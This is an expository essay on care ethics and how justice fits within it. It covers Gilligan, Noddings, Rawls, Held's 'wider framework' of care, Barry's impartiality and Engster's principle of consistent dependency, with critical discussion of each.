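# Care-based theories that treat justice as part of care

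## What care and justice mean in this debate

The ethics of care is a branch of moral philosophy that took shape in the early 1980s, mostly in the work of American feminist writers. Its founders held that looking after people, and the relationships in which people look after one another, matter morally in their own right, and that the leading moral theories had neglected both. Justice is the part of morality that deals with rights, fairness, equality and the distribution of benefits and burdens. For a time many philosophers treated care and justice as opposites, seeing care as personal, partial and tied to the particular case, and justice as impartial and general. Others came to think this contrast was badly drawn and argued that a morality of care can include justice. The philosophers Virginia Held and Eva Feder Kittay and the political theorists Daniel Engster and Joan Tronto have developed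 this view at length.

### Care as a practice and as a value

There is no agreed definition of care in this literature. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Care Ethics*, one of the most popular comes from Tronto and Bernice Fisher, who count as care everything people do to maintain and repair their "world" (their bodies, their selves and their surroundings) so that they can live in it as well as possible. Critics object that this includes almost any human activity. Diemut Bubeck defines care much more narrowly, as a mainly face-to-face activity that meets needs the person could not possibly meet alone. Bubeck calls anything done for someone who could manage without help "service", so cooking for a bedridden man is care but cooking for a healthy one is not. Engster's definition falls between these two. It covers helping people to meet their vital biological needs, to develop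 or keep their basic capabilities and to avoid unwanted pain. It includes paid work and looking after oneself, and it does not require affection.

How care is defined matters for justice. If care includes mending roads as well as nursing, most of what a government does is care, and the word distinguishes little. If care happens only face to face, a government can pay for it or organise it but cannot itself care for anyone.

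Most writers who want to join care to justice treat care as a practice, the work of meeting needs attentively and competently. They judge it by its results as well as its motives, so a devoted son who keeps forgetting his mother's medicine is not caring for her well. Other philosophers, such as Michael Slote, treat care as a motive, an attitude of empathy. Held and Kittay resist this view because it makes it easy to forget that care is work that somebody has to spend time doing.

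Held adds that care is also a value, the standard by which people judge whether caring relations and practices are good or bad. Care can go well as a practice and still be judged bad by this standard. Suppose a family leaves all the nursing of a sick father to one daughter, who does it superbly while her brothers do nothing. The father has what he needs, but someone who holds care as a value may still say the arrangement is bad, because it wears the daughter out and her brothers have learned to take her for granted. Without this standard, a care theorist could only describe how people look after each other.

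### Dependency

The debate rests on facts about human dependency, which here means being unable to meet one's own basic needs. Every human being begins life unable to eat, move about or keep warm without help, so every adult has received years of care. Most people become dependent again at some point, through serious illness or frail old age.

Dependency varies from case to case. An infant grows out of it, and care for infants is partly meant to bring that about. A person with a profound intellectual disability may need daily care for life, including after the parents who gave it have died. Many people with physical disabilities object to being called dependent. Writers in disability studies have argued that social arrangements create much of what is called dependency. For example, someone in a wheelchair needs help to enter a building with steps but not one with a ramp. This objection narrows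 the use of the word, but the word still applies to infants and patients in a coma.

Women do most care work, often to their own economic and political disadvantage. So dependency raises moral problems about both the person who needs care and the person who gives it. A theory of fair bargaining among independent adults fits neither problem well. An infant has nothing to bargain with, and a carer who bargained by threatening to leave would be putting the dependent person's life at risk.

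### How the contrast arose

The psychologist Carol Gilligan set out the contrast between care and justice in *In a Different Voice* (1982). Her mentor, Lawrence Kohlberg, had described moral development as progress toward universal principles. When he later included girls in his studies, they scored significantly lower than boys. One of his test questions was whether a man named Heinz should steal an overpriced drug to save his sick wife. A boy called Jake treats the question almost like a math problem. He reasons that life outweighs property, so Heinz should steal the drug, and that any reasonable person would agree. A girl called Amy says no, because Heinz might go to prison and leave his wife in a new predicament. She is confident that the druggist would help once someone explained the situation. Amy's answer looks immature on Kohlberg's scale, but Gilligan thought it was equally legitimate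 and that Amy saw the problem as one of relationships, which people can mend by talking.

Gilligan concluded that there are two moral perspectives. The basic command of the justice perspective is not to treat anyone unfairly, and that of the care perspective is not to turn away anyone in need. According to Santa Clara University, Gilligan compared them to an ambiguous drawing in which one viewer sees a vase and another sees two faces. The analogy explains how two people can see different things in the same problem and both be right about what is there. It is less helpful when the two perspectives favour different actions, since Heinz must either take the drug or not.

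Many readers took Gilligan to mean that men reason by justice and women by care. Gilligan denied this, having heard both sexes use the care perspective, but also reported that the perspective would have almost disappeared from the studies if women had been left out. Philosophers sympathetic to care were also wary of dividing moral reasoning by gender, and Carse (1991) called the idea that women speak in one moral voice "preposterous". According to Fundació Grífols, Gilligan later held that justice and care are equally important and apply to everyone, and that the real conflict is between democracy and patriarchy.

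In *Caring* (1984), the philosopher of education Nel Noddings analyses caring as a relation between two people, the "one-caring" and the "cared-for". The one-caring must be engrossed in the cared-for, which means taking in that person's situation as that person feels it. One of Noddings's examples is a teacher who loves mathematics and has a pupil who hates it. A caring teacher starts by asking what it would be like to find mathematics bleak, scary and boring, and what reason for learning it could appeal to someone who did, rather than by trying to get the boy to love it. The boy has a part as well, because caring is complete only when the cared-for receives it.

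Noddings draws broad conclusions from this scene. Since so much depends on the two people involved, general principles are a poor guide, and what one person must do does not show what another must do in a similar case. Nobody can care for everyone. People can "care about" strangers, in the sense of being ready to care for whoever crosses their path, but Noddings thinks this is different in kind from caring for someone. Obligation is therefore limited. It is absolute where a relation exists or could exist now, and it grows with the other's capacity to respond. Noddings writes, "I am not obliged to care for starving children in Africa", because that caring could be completed only if she abandoned people she was already obliged to care for. She applies the same reasoning to politics. An institution works by general rules and cannot meet a particular person as one-caring, so, in a deep sense,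 "no institution or nation can be ethical". Laws are useful, but at best they express in general terms what particular carers would want for cases already described.

In *Care Ethics and Natural Law Theory*, Engster (2004) calls this a form of philosophical anarchism and collects other feminists' objections to it. Claudia Card objected that it leaves our relationships with most people in the world without ethical significance because we will never know them. Bubeck saw it as the root of women's exploitation, since a carer who doesn't keep track of what she gives has no way to complain that the work is unfairly shared. The argument about institutions also holds only if caring consists of engrossment. If caring is the practice of meeting needs attentively and competently, a hospital or a pension office may do it well or badly. Engster reports that in *Starting at Home* (2002) Noddings conceded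 that caring about strangers helps to establish the conditions in which people can care for one another directly, and proposed public policies to that end, beginning with homes for the homeless.

### Rawls's theory of justice

Care theorists who argue with "justice" usually have in mind the theory of the American philosopher John Rawls. Held (2004), in *Care and Justice in a Global Context*, describes moral theory in the tradition of Immanuel Kant as a morality of justice and treats Rawls's *A Theory of Justice* (1971) as representative of it. Rawls (1985), in *Justice as Fairness*, restated the theory in a way that makes its starting points clearer.

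Rawls begins with a picture of society as a fair system of cooperation between free and equal people. They follow public rules that they accept, the terms are ones each could reasonably accept provided everyone else does too, and everyone who does their part benefits. He describes citizens to match this picture, as normal and fully cooperating members of society over a complete life who have two "moral powers". One is a sense of justice, the ability to understand and act on fair terms. The other is the capacity for a conception of the good, the ability to form, revise and pursue an idea of what is worth having in life. Citizens count as equals because they all have these powers to the degree that cooperation requires.

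The theory applies to what Rawls calls the basic structure, meaning a society's main political, social and economic institutions and how they fit together. These institutions shape people's prospects from birth, and few people who dislike them can realistically leave their society. The question is what rules would be fair for such institutions.

Rawls answers with a thought experiment called the original position. Every citizen has a representative, and the representatives must agree on principles for the basic structure from behind a "veil of ignorance". They do not know the race, sex, age, wealth, talents or beliefs of the people they represent. They do know general facts about human societies, and that resources are limited but not hopelessly scarce. No representative can then push for rules that favour the rich, men or Catholics, since the citizen they represent may be none of these.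 Rawls does not claim that this imaginary agreement binds anyone. He uses it to show which principles follow from conditions that we already think fair.

The representatives still need something to aim at. Rawls has them seek primary goods, which any citizen is presumed to want whatever else that citizen values. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *John Rawls* lists them, they are basic rights and liberties; freedom of movement and choice of occupation; the powers of offices and responsible positions; income and wealth; and the social bases of self-respect. Rawls argues that the representatives would choose two principles:

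1. Everyone has an equal right to a fully adequate scheme of basic liberties, compatible with the same scheme for all.
2. Social and economic inequalities are just only if they attach to positions open to all under fair equality of opportunity, and only if they bring the greatest benefit to the least advantaged. (The part about the least advantaged is the "difference principle".)

The liberties take priority over the second principle, and within that principle fair opportunity takes priority over the difference principle. The Stanford Encyclopedia illustrates the difference principle with an example. In one economy, the poorest group has an average income of 30,000, the middle group 90,000 and the richest 150,000. In another, the figures are 20,000, 100,000 and 500,000. Although the second economy is far richer overall, Rawls would choose the first because its poorest group does better. For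 the same reason, he would prefer the first to an economy in which everyone has 10,000.

Rawls grants that illness and accident are part of ordinary life and that society must provide for them, but he explicitly sets aside permanent disabilities so severe that they prevent a person from being a normal cooperating member of society. He does this to get a clear view of the basic question before taking on harder ones. Care theorists see the cases he sets aside as ordinary, and Kittay's criticism of Rawls starts from there.

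### Four ways to relate the two

A philosopher who accepts that both care and justice matter, or seem to, can relate them in four ways.

Care and justice may be rivals, so that thinking in terms of one means setting the other aside. Noddings comes closest to this view in her 1984 book, where she warns against being distracted by visions of "perfect justice". The example of the daughter and her brothers counts against this view, because the complaint about unfairness arises within the caring relation.

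Care and justice may govern separate spheres, care at home and justice in public. Mendus (1993) argues that considerations of care are largely limited to people we know and cause trouble when extended to the strangers with whom politics deals. Engster counts Brian Barry, Jürgen Habermas and Kohlberg among others who think care is unsuited to political relations. The worry about strangers is serious, but the two spheres are hard to keep apart. Rawls includes the family in the basic structure of society, and a government that funds nursing homes is already involved in care.

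On one view, justice comes first and care is permitted. Fair institutions set the limits, and within them people may devote themselves to whomever they love. Rawls's theory has room for this, since he includes attachments to other people in a citizen's conception of the good. Carse takes a similar position but wants both a strong conception of rights and an ethic that demands more than rights do. Merely permitting care is a problem because it makes care look like an optional way of life, when infants need care whether or not anyone chooses to provide it.

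In *The Meshing of Care and Justice* (1995), Held suggests that care, as a basic moral value, should be the larger framework into which justice fits. Anyone who accepts this view has to show that rights and fairness keep their force within that framework.

### Five questions for any theory

Placing justice within care settles very little unless the theorist also answers five questions. Noddings and Rawls give some idea of how much the answers can differ.

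1. *Why does anyone owe care?* For Noddings the duty comes from the value that people place on caring relations, having known them. Someone who places no value on them is hard to reach by this route. Rawls derives duties from terms that free and equal people would accept, which is firmer ground for cooperating adults and uncertain ground for people who will never be able to cooperate.
2. *What do they owe?* It could be attention to one person's particular wants, or a share of primary goods, or enough food, shelter and medical help to get by. These differ greatly in cost, and only some of them can be written into law.
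3. *Who must provide it?* Noddings points to whoever is in the relation or has been asked for help. Rawls points to institutions. Neither answer says which member of the family gets up at three in the morning.
4. *Who decides what a person needs?* A carer who relies on her own sense of the other's needs may override him, and several of Noddings's critics feared exactly that. Yet some dependent people cannot speak for themselves, and somebody has to judge.
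5. *How should people settle conflicts?* Rawls has an order of priority. Noddings has none, and considers instead a woman worn down by looking after a rude and ungrateful old father. She may free herself as far as she must in order to remain "minimally but actually caring". That is humane advice for one daughter. An official with one budget and two groups of patients would need something more definite.

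## Held: justice inside a wider framework of care

Virginia Held first proposed fitting justice into care in *The Meshing of Care and Justice*, a five-page essay, and spent the next decade working out what the proposal involves. *The Ethics of Care* (Held 2006) gives the fullest version. She takes it as settled that morality needs both values. Care alone, as in Noddings's early work, has no good way to deal with racial discrimination, domestic violence or war. Justice is also not enough by itself, because if women won equality by becoming the unattached individuals that theories of justice describe, nobody would be left to look after families and friendships. She then asks how the two values fit together, and rejects four answers before giving her own.

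### Four models that Held rejects

Gilligan thought that a person can take up the perspective of justice or of care, but not both at once. Held objects that this doesn't help people decide which to choose when they have to act on one, as a parent or a judge does.

Held also rejects the idea that justice belongs to public life and care to private life, though she finds it plausible at first sight. Families need a fair division of housework and protection from violence, and someone nursing an old parent can go from helping to domineering. Governments can run schools and welfare programmes with or without attention to the people who use them.

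Held once considered a third possibility, that justice sets a moral minimum. On this view, justice forbids beating or starving a child, and care supplies the joy and laughter that make a childhood good. She gave up this view for two reasons. Justice goes beyond a minimum, since people can keep improving their understanding of rights and equality. Care also has a minimum, because a child needs some affection to develop normally, and a right to food and medicine does not provide it.

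In the last model, Rawls's, justice sets outer limits and permits care within them. Held replies that if anything sets near-absolute limits on what people may pursue, it is a child's need for basic care, and that this need limits even the pursuit of justice. Someone who left a baby alone all day to campaign for fair wages would act wrongly, however good the cause. This reply shows that care can also set limits, but it does not show that justice sets none. A defender of Rawls could add that the baby has a right to care, which would make the limit a matter of justice. Held's best answer is her point about affection, which a parent can hardly give merely because the child is entitled to it.

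### Two arguments for putting care first

Held argues that caring relations form the wider framework within which people should demand justice. She supports this view with two arguments that are easy to confuse.

One of Held's arguments is that care can exist without justice, but justice cannot exist without care. Traditional families have had little justice in them, yet people in them raised children and nursed the sick. Without years of care for every infant, there would be no people to hold rights, no families to reform and no courts.

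Held's other argument is that care is "more inclusive as a value" than justice. A parent who cares well for two children will also treat them fairly and respect their growing independence, so good care includes much of what justice requires. But a parent could divide everything equally between the children, violate none of their rights and still bring them up coldly. Held sees something similar in whole societies, where people who give one another only the respect that justice requires may not trust one another.

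Held extends the argument about dependence from the family to the state by claiming that rights presuppose care. Social contract theorists often say their theories need not mention affection because they concern strangers. Held answers that the people making the contract are not really strangers, since they have to know who is party to the agreement before they can agree on their rights. She cites the political theorist John Keane, who points out that a democracy cannot decide democratically which people belong to it. Contract theories take the boundaries of the group for granted, and the ethnic wars and secessions of the 1990s showed how much this assumption leaves out.

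Rights also depend on people being willing to respect them. Self-interest gives people a reason to respect the rights of those who can retaliate, but it does not protect those who are too weak to do so. Held cites the long history of domination and exploitation as evidence that the weak are safe only when others care what happens to them. She grants that the caring that political institutions need "may be quite minimal", and she does not expect citizens to feel for one another what parents feel for children.

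These are good reasons to think that a system of rights needs some bond between citizens, but weaker reasons to call that bond care. A shared religion, national pride or fear of a neighbouring state can also unite people, and such bonds have often made them crueller to outsiders. Rawls would add that citizens have a sense of justice, which can move them to respect the rights of people for whom they feel nothing. Held could reply that nobody acquires a sense of justice without having been cared for. That is probably true, but it only explains how people acquire the motive, which could still be one of justice.

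### The tapestry

Held treats care as the wider value, but she refuses to treat justice as one kind of care or to derive the rules of fairness from it. She suspects that the wish to reduce one value to another comes from the sciences, which try to explain many things by a few laws, whereas morality has to recommend how to live. Kantians try to bring all of morality under one test, whether everyone could act on the same principle, and utilitarians try to bring it under another, how much an action adds to everyone's welfare. Held thinks Kantian reasoning suits much of law and utilitarian reasoning suits many choices of public policy, but neither suits friendship, in which the particular person matters more than anything that person has in common with others. Deriving everything from care would repeat the mistake of trying to reduce all of morality to one value.

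Held offers the image of a painting, a tapestry or a glass sculpture in place of reduction. Caring relations make up the overall design, which has prominent parts organised around justice and around utility, and many smaller details concerning the virtues. The parts should be in harmony, but they can differ greatly from one another.

Held considers two objections to this. One is that children cannot learn morality without simple principles. She replies that nobody teaches children the principle of utility. Adults teach them to care about other people, treat them fairly and not hurt them, and children learn each of these without deriving it from the others. The other is that a theory cannot be like a work of art. Held answers that morality is a practice, as the arts are, and nobody expects to reduce painting to needlework or glassblowing.

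The weaving image explains how a courtroom can belong to a caring society without anyone in it acting like a parent. It is much less useful when justice and care conflict, because it gives no grounds for deciding which should take priority in a given situation.

### Law, welfare and custody

Held sees law as the domain of justice. Lawyers treat people as separate individuals with equal rights. Held thinks this describes human beings poorly, because they depend on one another throughout their lives, but she accepts it as a useful fiction for legal purposes, partly because of what rights have achieved. She cites the legal scholar Patricia Williams, who argued that African Americans gained little politically by describing their needs and much more by claiming rights. Another of her examples is sexual harassment. Women had suffered it for generations before the law recognised a claim against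 it, which gave them a name for the injury and a way to seek relief. Rights can also help a woman leave a family or community that mistreats her.

In an interview with Richard Marshall, Held says that the ethics of care applies most fully to family and friends, and that weaker caring relations should hold among all people. Within those weaker relations, she says, Kantian norms should roughly guide the law and utilitarian norms should roughly guide political institutions. She objects that philosophers have taken ways of thinking that belong in court and applied them to all of morality. She also expects the role of law to shrink in a more caring society, because she believes fewer people would turn to crime if they had been better looked after as children.

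Two cases from *The Ethics of Care* show how the map works. The first is welfare for people who cannot support themselves. Someone thinking about justice will say that everyone has a right to the means to live, and will probably arrange payments such as pensions and unemployment benefit. Held thinks payments are the better policy for a competent adult who has lost a job and lacks only money. They leave her in charge of her own life, whereas a social worker may start to run it for her, out of paternalism or because of the agency's rules.

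Other people have more complicated needs. Some had poor care as children, at home and at school, and never learned to hold down a job. Others are ill or disabled. They need help from particular people who respond to them as individuals, and Held says that "a machine turning out equal payments" cannot give it. Where possible, the help should reduce their need for it. Where the need is permanent, those who help should take care not to dominate or humiliate them. Held thinks that combining the two approaches, by saying that everyone is entitled to whatever care they need to develop properly, gives an empty formula until someone decides who should get money and who should get personal help.

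The welfare case gives Held's view some support. To choose between the cheque and the visit, an official has to pay attention to what the recipient needs, which is what care consists of. So care guides the decision about when to use a tool of justice. But the official also has to divide a budget between the unemployed and disabled people who need daily help. Attention to each person will reveal needs in both groups, probably more than the budget can meet. Dividing the money is a question of fairness that Held's framework does not resolve.

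Her second case is child custody. Two parents are divorcing and will live far apart, so their child must live with one of them. A court that thinks in terms of rights may ask who the genetic parent is, or which parent earns more and can provide better. Held prefers the questions a court would ask if it thought in terms of care: who has been looking after the child, and which parent the child trusts more. She draws on Selma Sevenhuijsen, who argues that legal reasoning about equal parental rights leaves no room for evidence about attachment and ignores differences of power between the parents.

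Most people would probably agree with Held about what the court should ask. But custody is a legal matter, and she assigns law to justice. She says only that justice should "generally" have priority there, however, and treats family law as an area where it reaches its limits. Fairness also matters in this case. Suppose the couple had agreed that one would earn and the other would stay at home. The parent who earned may now lose the child for having kept to the agreement. This may still be the right result for the child, but the judge should consider the parent's complaint of unfairness.

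### Does necessity show moral priority?

Held herself points out an obvious weakness in the argument that justice depends on care. Even if care is necessary for justice, that doesn't show that care is morally important. Many philosophers think that questions about fair shares arise only when goods are moderately scarce, since people with plenty of everything would have no reason to argue over shares. They don't conclude from this that scarcity is better than plenty.

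Held considers care in the family, like life, to be good as well as necessary. She is more tentative about society, writing that she is "starting to think" that care has moral priority there too. Her reason is that people can best raise other moral questions within caring relations. She also argues that a society will not hold together for long if its members always put their own interests and rights first.

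The word "care" still raises a difficulty. When Held says that care has existed without justice, she means care as a practice, since families ruled by husbands and fathers did feed children and nurse the old. But those families do badly when judged by care as a value, as Held accepts, because she holds that only a feminist ethic deserves to be called an ethic of care. The care that justice needs seems to be fairly ordinary, because the people who drew up the first bills of rights grew up in the kind of household she condemns. Held claims that there can be no justice without "the care that has value", but her historical evidence supports only the weaker claim that justice needs care good enough to raise children. It does not show that the better kind of care she recommends comes before justice.

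The argument that care includes more than justice does not depend on history, so it avoids this problem, but it has to deal with cases in which justice seems to take priority. Held discusses a father who threatens to disown his daughter unless she marries the man he has chosen. She agrees that the daughter may put her right to choose a husband above her tie to her father, and that a child who suffers severe violence at home is better off losing his family than his life. Held says that these are failures of care as much as failures of justice, since a caring father would not make such a threat. That is true, but a philosopher who thinks justice includes care can also call every neglected child a victim of injustice. If failures of justice can be described as failures of care and vice versa, these descriptions cannot show which value is wider.

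Held defends a modest priority for care. She says people should appeal to principles of justice on questions of rights, because care will not handle them well. Care has priority as the background that keeps a society together, but it need not prevail in every dispute within that society. This makes her view more plausible, and less useful to someone who hoped the wider framework would settle conflicts.

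### Where one domain ends

If justice comes first in some domains and care in others, it matters a good deal where the boundaries lie. Held gives examples of domains where it makes sense to think of people as abstract individuals: public law, taxation, commercial transactions, and the protection of basic rights and basic equality, including at home. These examples alone are not enough to classify a new case.

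A proposal by the philosopher Marilyn Friedman, which Held finds compatible with her own view, shows both the appeal of dividing morality by domain and the problem with it. Friedman considers a woman whose partner beats her, but who wants to stay with him and will not press charges. Friedman thinks the courts should prosecute him anyway, and make the woman testify if necessary, because prosecution has been shown to reduce violence against women overall. But she thinks social workers should accept the woman's own account of her situation and not override her decisions.

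The division makes sense because prosecutors and social workers have different jobs. But the reason for prosecuting is that fewer women will suffer violence, which is a utilitarian reason that someone who cared about those women could also give. Knowing that a case is in court is not enough to decide which value to apply, or how much of the state's response to violence should go through the courts. Held admits that moral theories "are still needed" to show how to apply the different models.

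Held's cases suggest a rough test. Justice reasoning works well when people can act for themselves and treating them alike loses nothing important. Care is the better guide when the answer depends on a person's particular history or on a relationship that cannot be replaced. This explains why Held would send money to the unemployed worker and why she would ask the court to look at who has brought up the child. The test helps less with an old man whose judgment is failing but not gone, because overruling him and leaving him alone can each wrong him.

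### Barry's alternative: care inside justice

The British political philosopher Brian Barry reversed Held's arrangement, holding that justice sets the limits within which care operates. His *Justice as Impartiality* (1995) offers the most careful version of this view, and he used it to answer care theorists directly.

Barry's answer depends on distinguishing two levels of impartiality. First-order impartiality means being impartial in everyday life, for instance by doing no more for one's own child than for anyone else's. Second-order impartiality requires a society's rules to be ones that free and equal people could all accept. Cross (2001) explains in *A Theory of Impartial Justice* that Barry takes his test of acceptable rules from the philosopher T. M. Scanlon. The test involves hypothetical people who want to find rules that others with the same wish could also accept. Unlike the people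 behind Rawls's veil of ignorance, they know who they are and what they want from life. A rule passes if none of them could reasonably reject it.

People could reasonably reject a rule that left too little room for personal choice, so second-order impartiality permits a good deal of partiality. People may choose their friends as they like. Parents should be fair between their own children but need not do as much for other people's. *Second-order Impartiality and Public Sphere* (Sládeček 2016) adds that parents may not favor their own child when judging a competition the child has entered. Barry thought that critics of impartiality were attacking the first-order kind, which he did not defend. In his view, justice and care deal with different matters and cannot really conflict.

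One of Held's replies is that the two levels collapse into one. People have to act one action at a time, and whenever a lower-level permission conflicts with the principle above it, the principle overrides it, so impartiality always takes priority. Philosophers have used the same argument against utilitarians who say that people should follow useful rules instead of calculating each time. It works well there because the principle of utility applies to every action and can therefore contradict the rule. Barry's principle applies only to rules, and doesn't separately determine whether a particular father should go home to his daughter, so the permission has less to conflict with.

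Held also constructs a case to show that care and impartial morality can conflict. A father is a teacher with a special gift for helping troubled children. He calculates that he would do more good by staying late at school, even after counting the good that his time at home would do his own child. Held stipulates that he should also stay according to impartial rules acceptable to everyone. He nevertheless thinks he should go home, because this is his child and their relationship matters no less than universal rules do. He does not have to believe that every father should do the same.

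The case is strong against utilitarians, whose own principle could lead to this result. It is weaker against Barry, because Held only stipulates that his test goes against the father. Barry would say that parents could reasonably reject any rule that demanded so much of them. Held defends her method by comparing the case to a standard objection to utilitarianism, in which a torture show gives its audience more pleasure than it gives its victims pain. But in that objection the bad result follows from the utilitarian's own principle, so Held would have to show that the teacher's extra hours follow from Barry's.

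Held's most persuasive reply is that Barry gets the source of the obligation wrong when he lets the father go home because an impartial rule permits it. If officials came to take a child away and asked the mother why she cared about this one, she would be more likely to answer that the child is hers than that the child has a conscious life, as all children do. A son may honour his father because all people should honour their fathers, or because this man spent years bringing him up. Held believes that the second reason can carry moral weight without a general rule to justify it.

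Held still has to explain what is wrong with bad relationships. White supremacists are loyal to one another, and she agrees with Friedman that their loyalty has no moral worth. She accepts that considerations of justice can show that some relationships are unjustifiable and should end. But if a relationship's claims count only once it has met standards of justice, then justice is again an outer limit on care. Held replies that bad relationships are often bad because of a failure of care. The supremacists, however, may look after one another very well. The people they wrong are outside the relationship, so Held has to rely on the wider but weaker care that she thinks everyone owes to strangers.

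Bubeck similarly asked Barry why impartial rules should always overrule other moral considerations. According to Cross, Barry said of the care theorists, "If they are right, I am wrong", and did not argue the point further. He also feared that if everyone put care first, families would look after themselves at the expense of everyone else, which he thought worse than plain selfishness. Bubeck answered that care can in principle extend to anybody, and hoped that people with different ideals could reach a shared conception of justice through discussion. Cross suspects this is too optimistic, since people with deep convictions may need impartial rules before they can have a fair conversation. The same doubt applies to Held's network of caring relations, because the people in it who are easiest to ignore most need a rule that guarantees them a hearing.

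Sládeček uses the case of Heinz and the drug to suggest a way of bringing the two positions closer. Barry blamed a society that lets people die because they cannot afford medicine, but held that this does not give Heinz a right to steal. Sládeček agrees that a court may convict Heinz, but thinks it should recognise his duty to his wife by giving him a light sentence, and should punish more harshly a thief who meant to resell the drug. Impartial institutions can then take reasons of care into account. Held would probably welcome the light sentence but still object that the law is deciding how much a husband's reasons are worth.

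The disagreement also affects welfare policy. Barry believed that justice requires a modern society to provide health care, education and social security. He left their level and organisation to ordinary politics, in which citizens argue from their own ideas of a good life. On that view, people who want the state to provide personal care as well as cash have to win the vote, like people who want a new park. Held thinks that a society which treats care as one preference among others fails to see that it depends on care. She argues that meeting every child's needs should be among its main goals, whether or not the idea is popular.

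## Engster: why dependence creates a duty to care

Held puts care before justice partly because no society could last without care. But a society can depend on something without every member having a duty to supply it. Society depends on farming, for example, yet most people have no duty to farm. Since 2004, Daniel Engster has tried to solve this problem by deriving a duty to care for strangers from facts about everyone's own life.

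Care ethicists have a practical reason to want an argument for a duty to care. Miller (2005) points out that they tend to assume people will respond to need when they meet it, although indifference is widespread. Women also do most of the caring, and if there is a duty to care, the people who leave it to them might be failing to do something they owe. Miller tries to derive this duty from Kant's ethics, while Engster tries to derive it from human dependence.

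### The 2004 version: care for the sake of community

In 2004 Engster wanted a foundation for rights to the things people need in order to live and develop their abilities. The philosophers Martha Nussbaum and John Finnis had both defended such rights, but Engster thought that neither had shown why anyone must respect them. His own argument runs as follows:

1. Everyone needs to live in a community in order to develop and do well.
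2. No community can exist, and nobody can take part in one, without practices of caring.
3. Those practices require people to respect and foster one another's basic goods, such as life, health and imagination.
4. So anyone who wants to live in a moral community should care for others.

Much of the evidence for the second premise concerns children, who must be raised before they can cooperate with anyone. Engster adds the economist Nancy Folbre's point that markets work only because somebody has brought up people who keep their contracts. He also draws on the psychoanalyst Jessica Benjamin and the philosopher Axel Honneth, who argue that people denied attention and recognition often turn to coercion or revolt.

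Engster calls his conclusion a hypothetical imperative, Kant's term for an instruction that applies only to people with a certain aim. "Leave now if you want to catch the train" doesn't apply to someone who is staying at home. Engster's imperative has a similar limit, and he concedes that many people ignore caring every day without bringing society down. Someone who wants the benefits of community can therefore leave the caring to others and hope that enough of them do it.

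Engster takes his answer from the philosopher Annette Baier, who called free riding on the care that produces each new generation "at best churlish, at worst manifestly unjust". But if free riding is wrong because it is unjust, his argument relies on a standard of fairness that he has not derived from care.

### What Engster takes from Gewirth

In *Rethinking Care Theory* (2005), Engster wrote that no one had yet fully developed an account of the obligation to care, and he set out to provide one. He took his method from the American philosopher Alan Gewirth, whose *Reason and Morality* (1978) tries to show that anyone who acts at all must accept that other people have rights.

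Gewirth starts with a person who acts for any purpose at all. She must think the purpose worth pursuing, so she must also value freedom and basic well-being, because she cannot pursue any purpose without them. Gewirth argues that she must also claim a right to them, since otherwise she would have to accept that other people may take away her ability to act. Her only ground for claiming this right is that she acts for purposes. Other people do too, so she must grant them the same right or contradict herself.

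Gewirth calls this method "dialectically necessary". It identifies what people's actions commit them to, whatever they believe. So selfish people cannot escape the argument by having selfish opinions, because they also act for purposes.

Engster keeps Gewirth's method and final appeal to consistency, but starts from dependence instead of autonomy. His argument centers on someone who will die without another person's help, rather than on someone making choices.

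### The principle of consistent dependency

Engster put this argument at the base of a whole political theory in *The Heart of Justice* (2007). Engster (2006), in *Care Ethics and Animal Welfare*, sets it out in five steps:

1. Unless they indicate otherwise, human beings value staying alive, developing and using their basic abilities, and avoiding unwanted pain.
2. Everyone depends on other people for these things, certainly in childhood and usually again later.
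3. So everyone claims care when in need. At least implicitly, they assert that others should help them when they cannot reasonably manage alone.
4. Anyone who makes this claim implies a general principle, that capable people ought to help those in need when their other caring obligations allow it.
5. Since everyone has relied on this principle, everyone must accept it when others appeal to it.

Engster calls the last step the principle of consistent dependency. In his view, someone who has relied on other people's care and then refuses to help a person in need breaks the principle of noncontradiction and is a hypocrite.

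The duty to care does not require anyone to put themselves in significant danger, seriously damage their own long-term well-being or neglect people who already depend on them. Engster thinks these limits follow from the argument, because a person who asks for care on the basis of a general principle cannot treat her own needs as more important than everyone else's, including her carer's.

The step from a particular claim to a general principle needs the most support. A hungry child wants food from somebody, and it is not obvious that this commits her to a view about everyone who is hungry. Engster gives two reasons to think it does. People in need cannot know in advance who will be able to help them, so they are in effect calling on anyone who can. Carers also need care. The mother of a newborn may need a midwife, someone to cook and a doctor if she falls ill, so the baby's claim on her involves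 claims on them too.

Engster admits that the argument is circular. Each person has a duty to care because they have claimed care from others, who had themselves claimed it from others before them. He allows that somebody long ago may have met the first claim out of kindness. He thinks this does not matter, because everyone now alive has claimed care.

The principle accounts well for duties to people who will never be able to help anyone. A baby with a profound intellectual disability has the same claim to care as any other baby, because it needs care, as everyone once did. Engster calls this case a paradigm of what people owe one another, whereas Rawls set aside severe permanent disabilities as a problem for later.

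The principle does not, however, extend to animals in general. Engster argues that wanting to survive commits people only to helping creatures that necessarily depend on human care, and most animals can live without it. He thinks pulling a drowning cat out of a pond would be good, but not strictly a duty. People do owe care to pets and farm animals, because they have made those animals dependent.

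This way of excluding animals creates a problem for the rest of the argument. If people are committed only to what their own survival required, a critic can argue that they have no duty to strangers on another continent. Their survival as babies required some adults to look after some babies, but it may not have required anyone to help people so far away. Engster's two reasons show that the duty must extend beyond the family, but a village could probably supply both the unknown helper and the carers for the carer.

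### Can an infant make a claim?

Infancy is the only period of dependence that everyone goes through. Some adults ask for very little after childhood, are never seriously ill, and die suddenly. So to show that everyone has a duty to care, the argument has to work for dependence in infancy.

Engster says that babies show a wish to survive by clinging, suckling and crying, and that their demands are stronger than pleas for kindness. Using an idea from the philosopher Joel Feinberg, he treats these demands as aspirational claims, which a person can assert before anyone has shown them to be valid. He does not yet assume that anyone else has to accept them. He also quotes Nussbaum's remark that a baby whose carer fails it becomes angry "as if" someone had slighted a right of its own.

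The words "as if" are a large concession. A crying baby wants milk, but it cannot assert that somebody *ought* to bring milk, because it has no idea of obligation. Even an adult can ask for help without thinking it is owed. A driver who has run out of petrol may ask a passing motorist for a lift and believe that the motorist is entitled to refuse. Gewirth faces a similar difficulty in moving from what a person needs to what she claims as a right, but he is discussing people who can reflect on what they are doing. Engster's clearest examples of claims come from people who can call out, such as a drowning swimmer, and not everyone has been in that position.

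Carter (2025), in *Necessary Care, Moral Practices, and the Cultivation of Competent Carers*, gives a slightly different account of Engster's reasoning, in which anyone who survived infancy made an implicit demand for care that other people treated as legitimate. This fairly describes what happens between babies and parents, but the parents are the ones who treat the demand as legitimate, and that does not commit the baby to anything.

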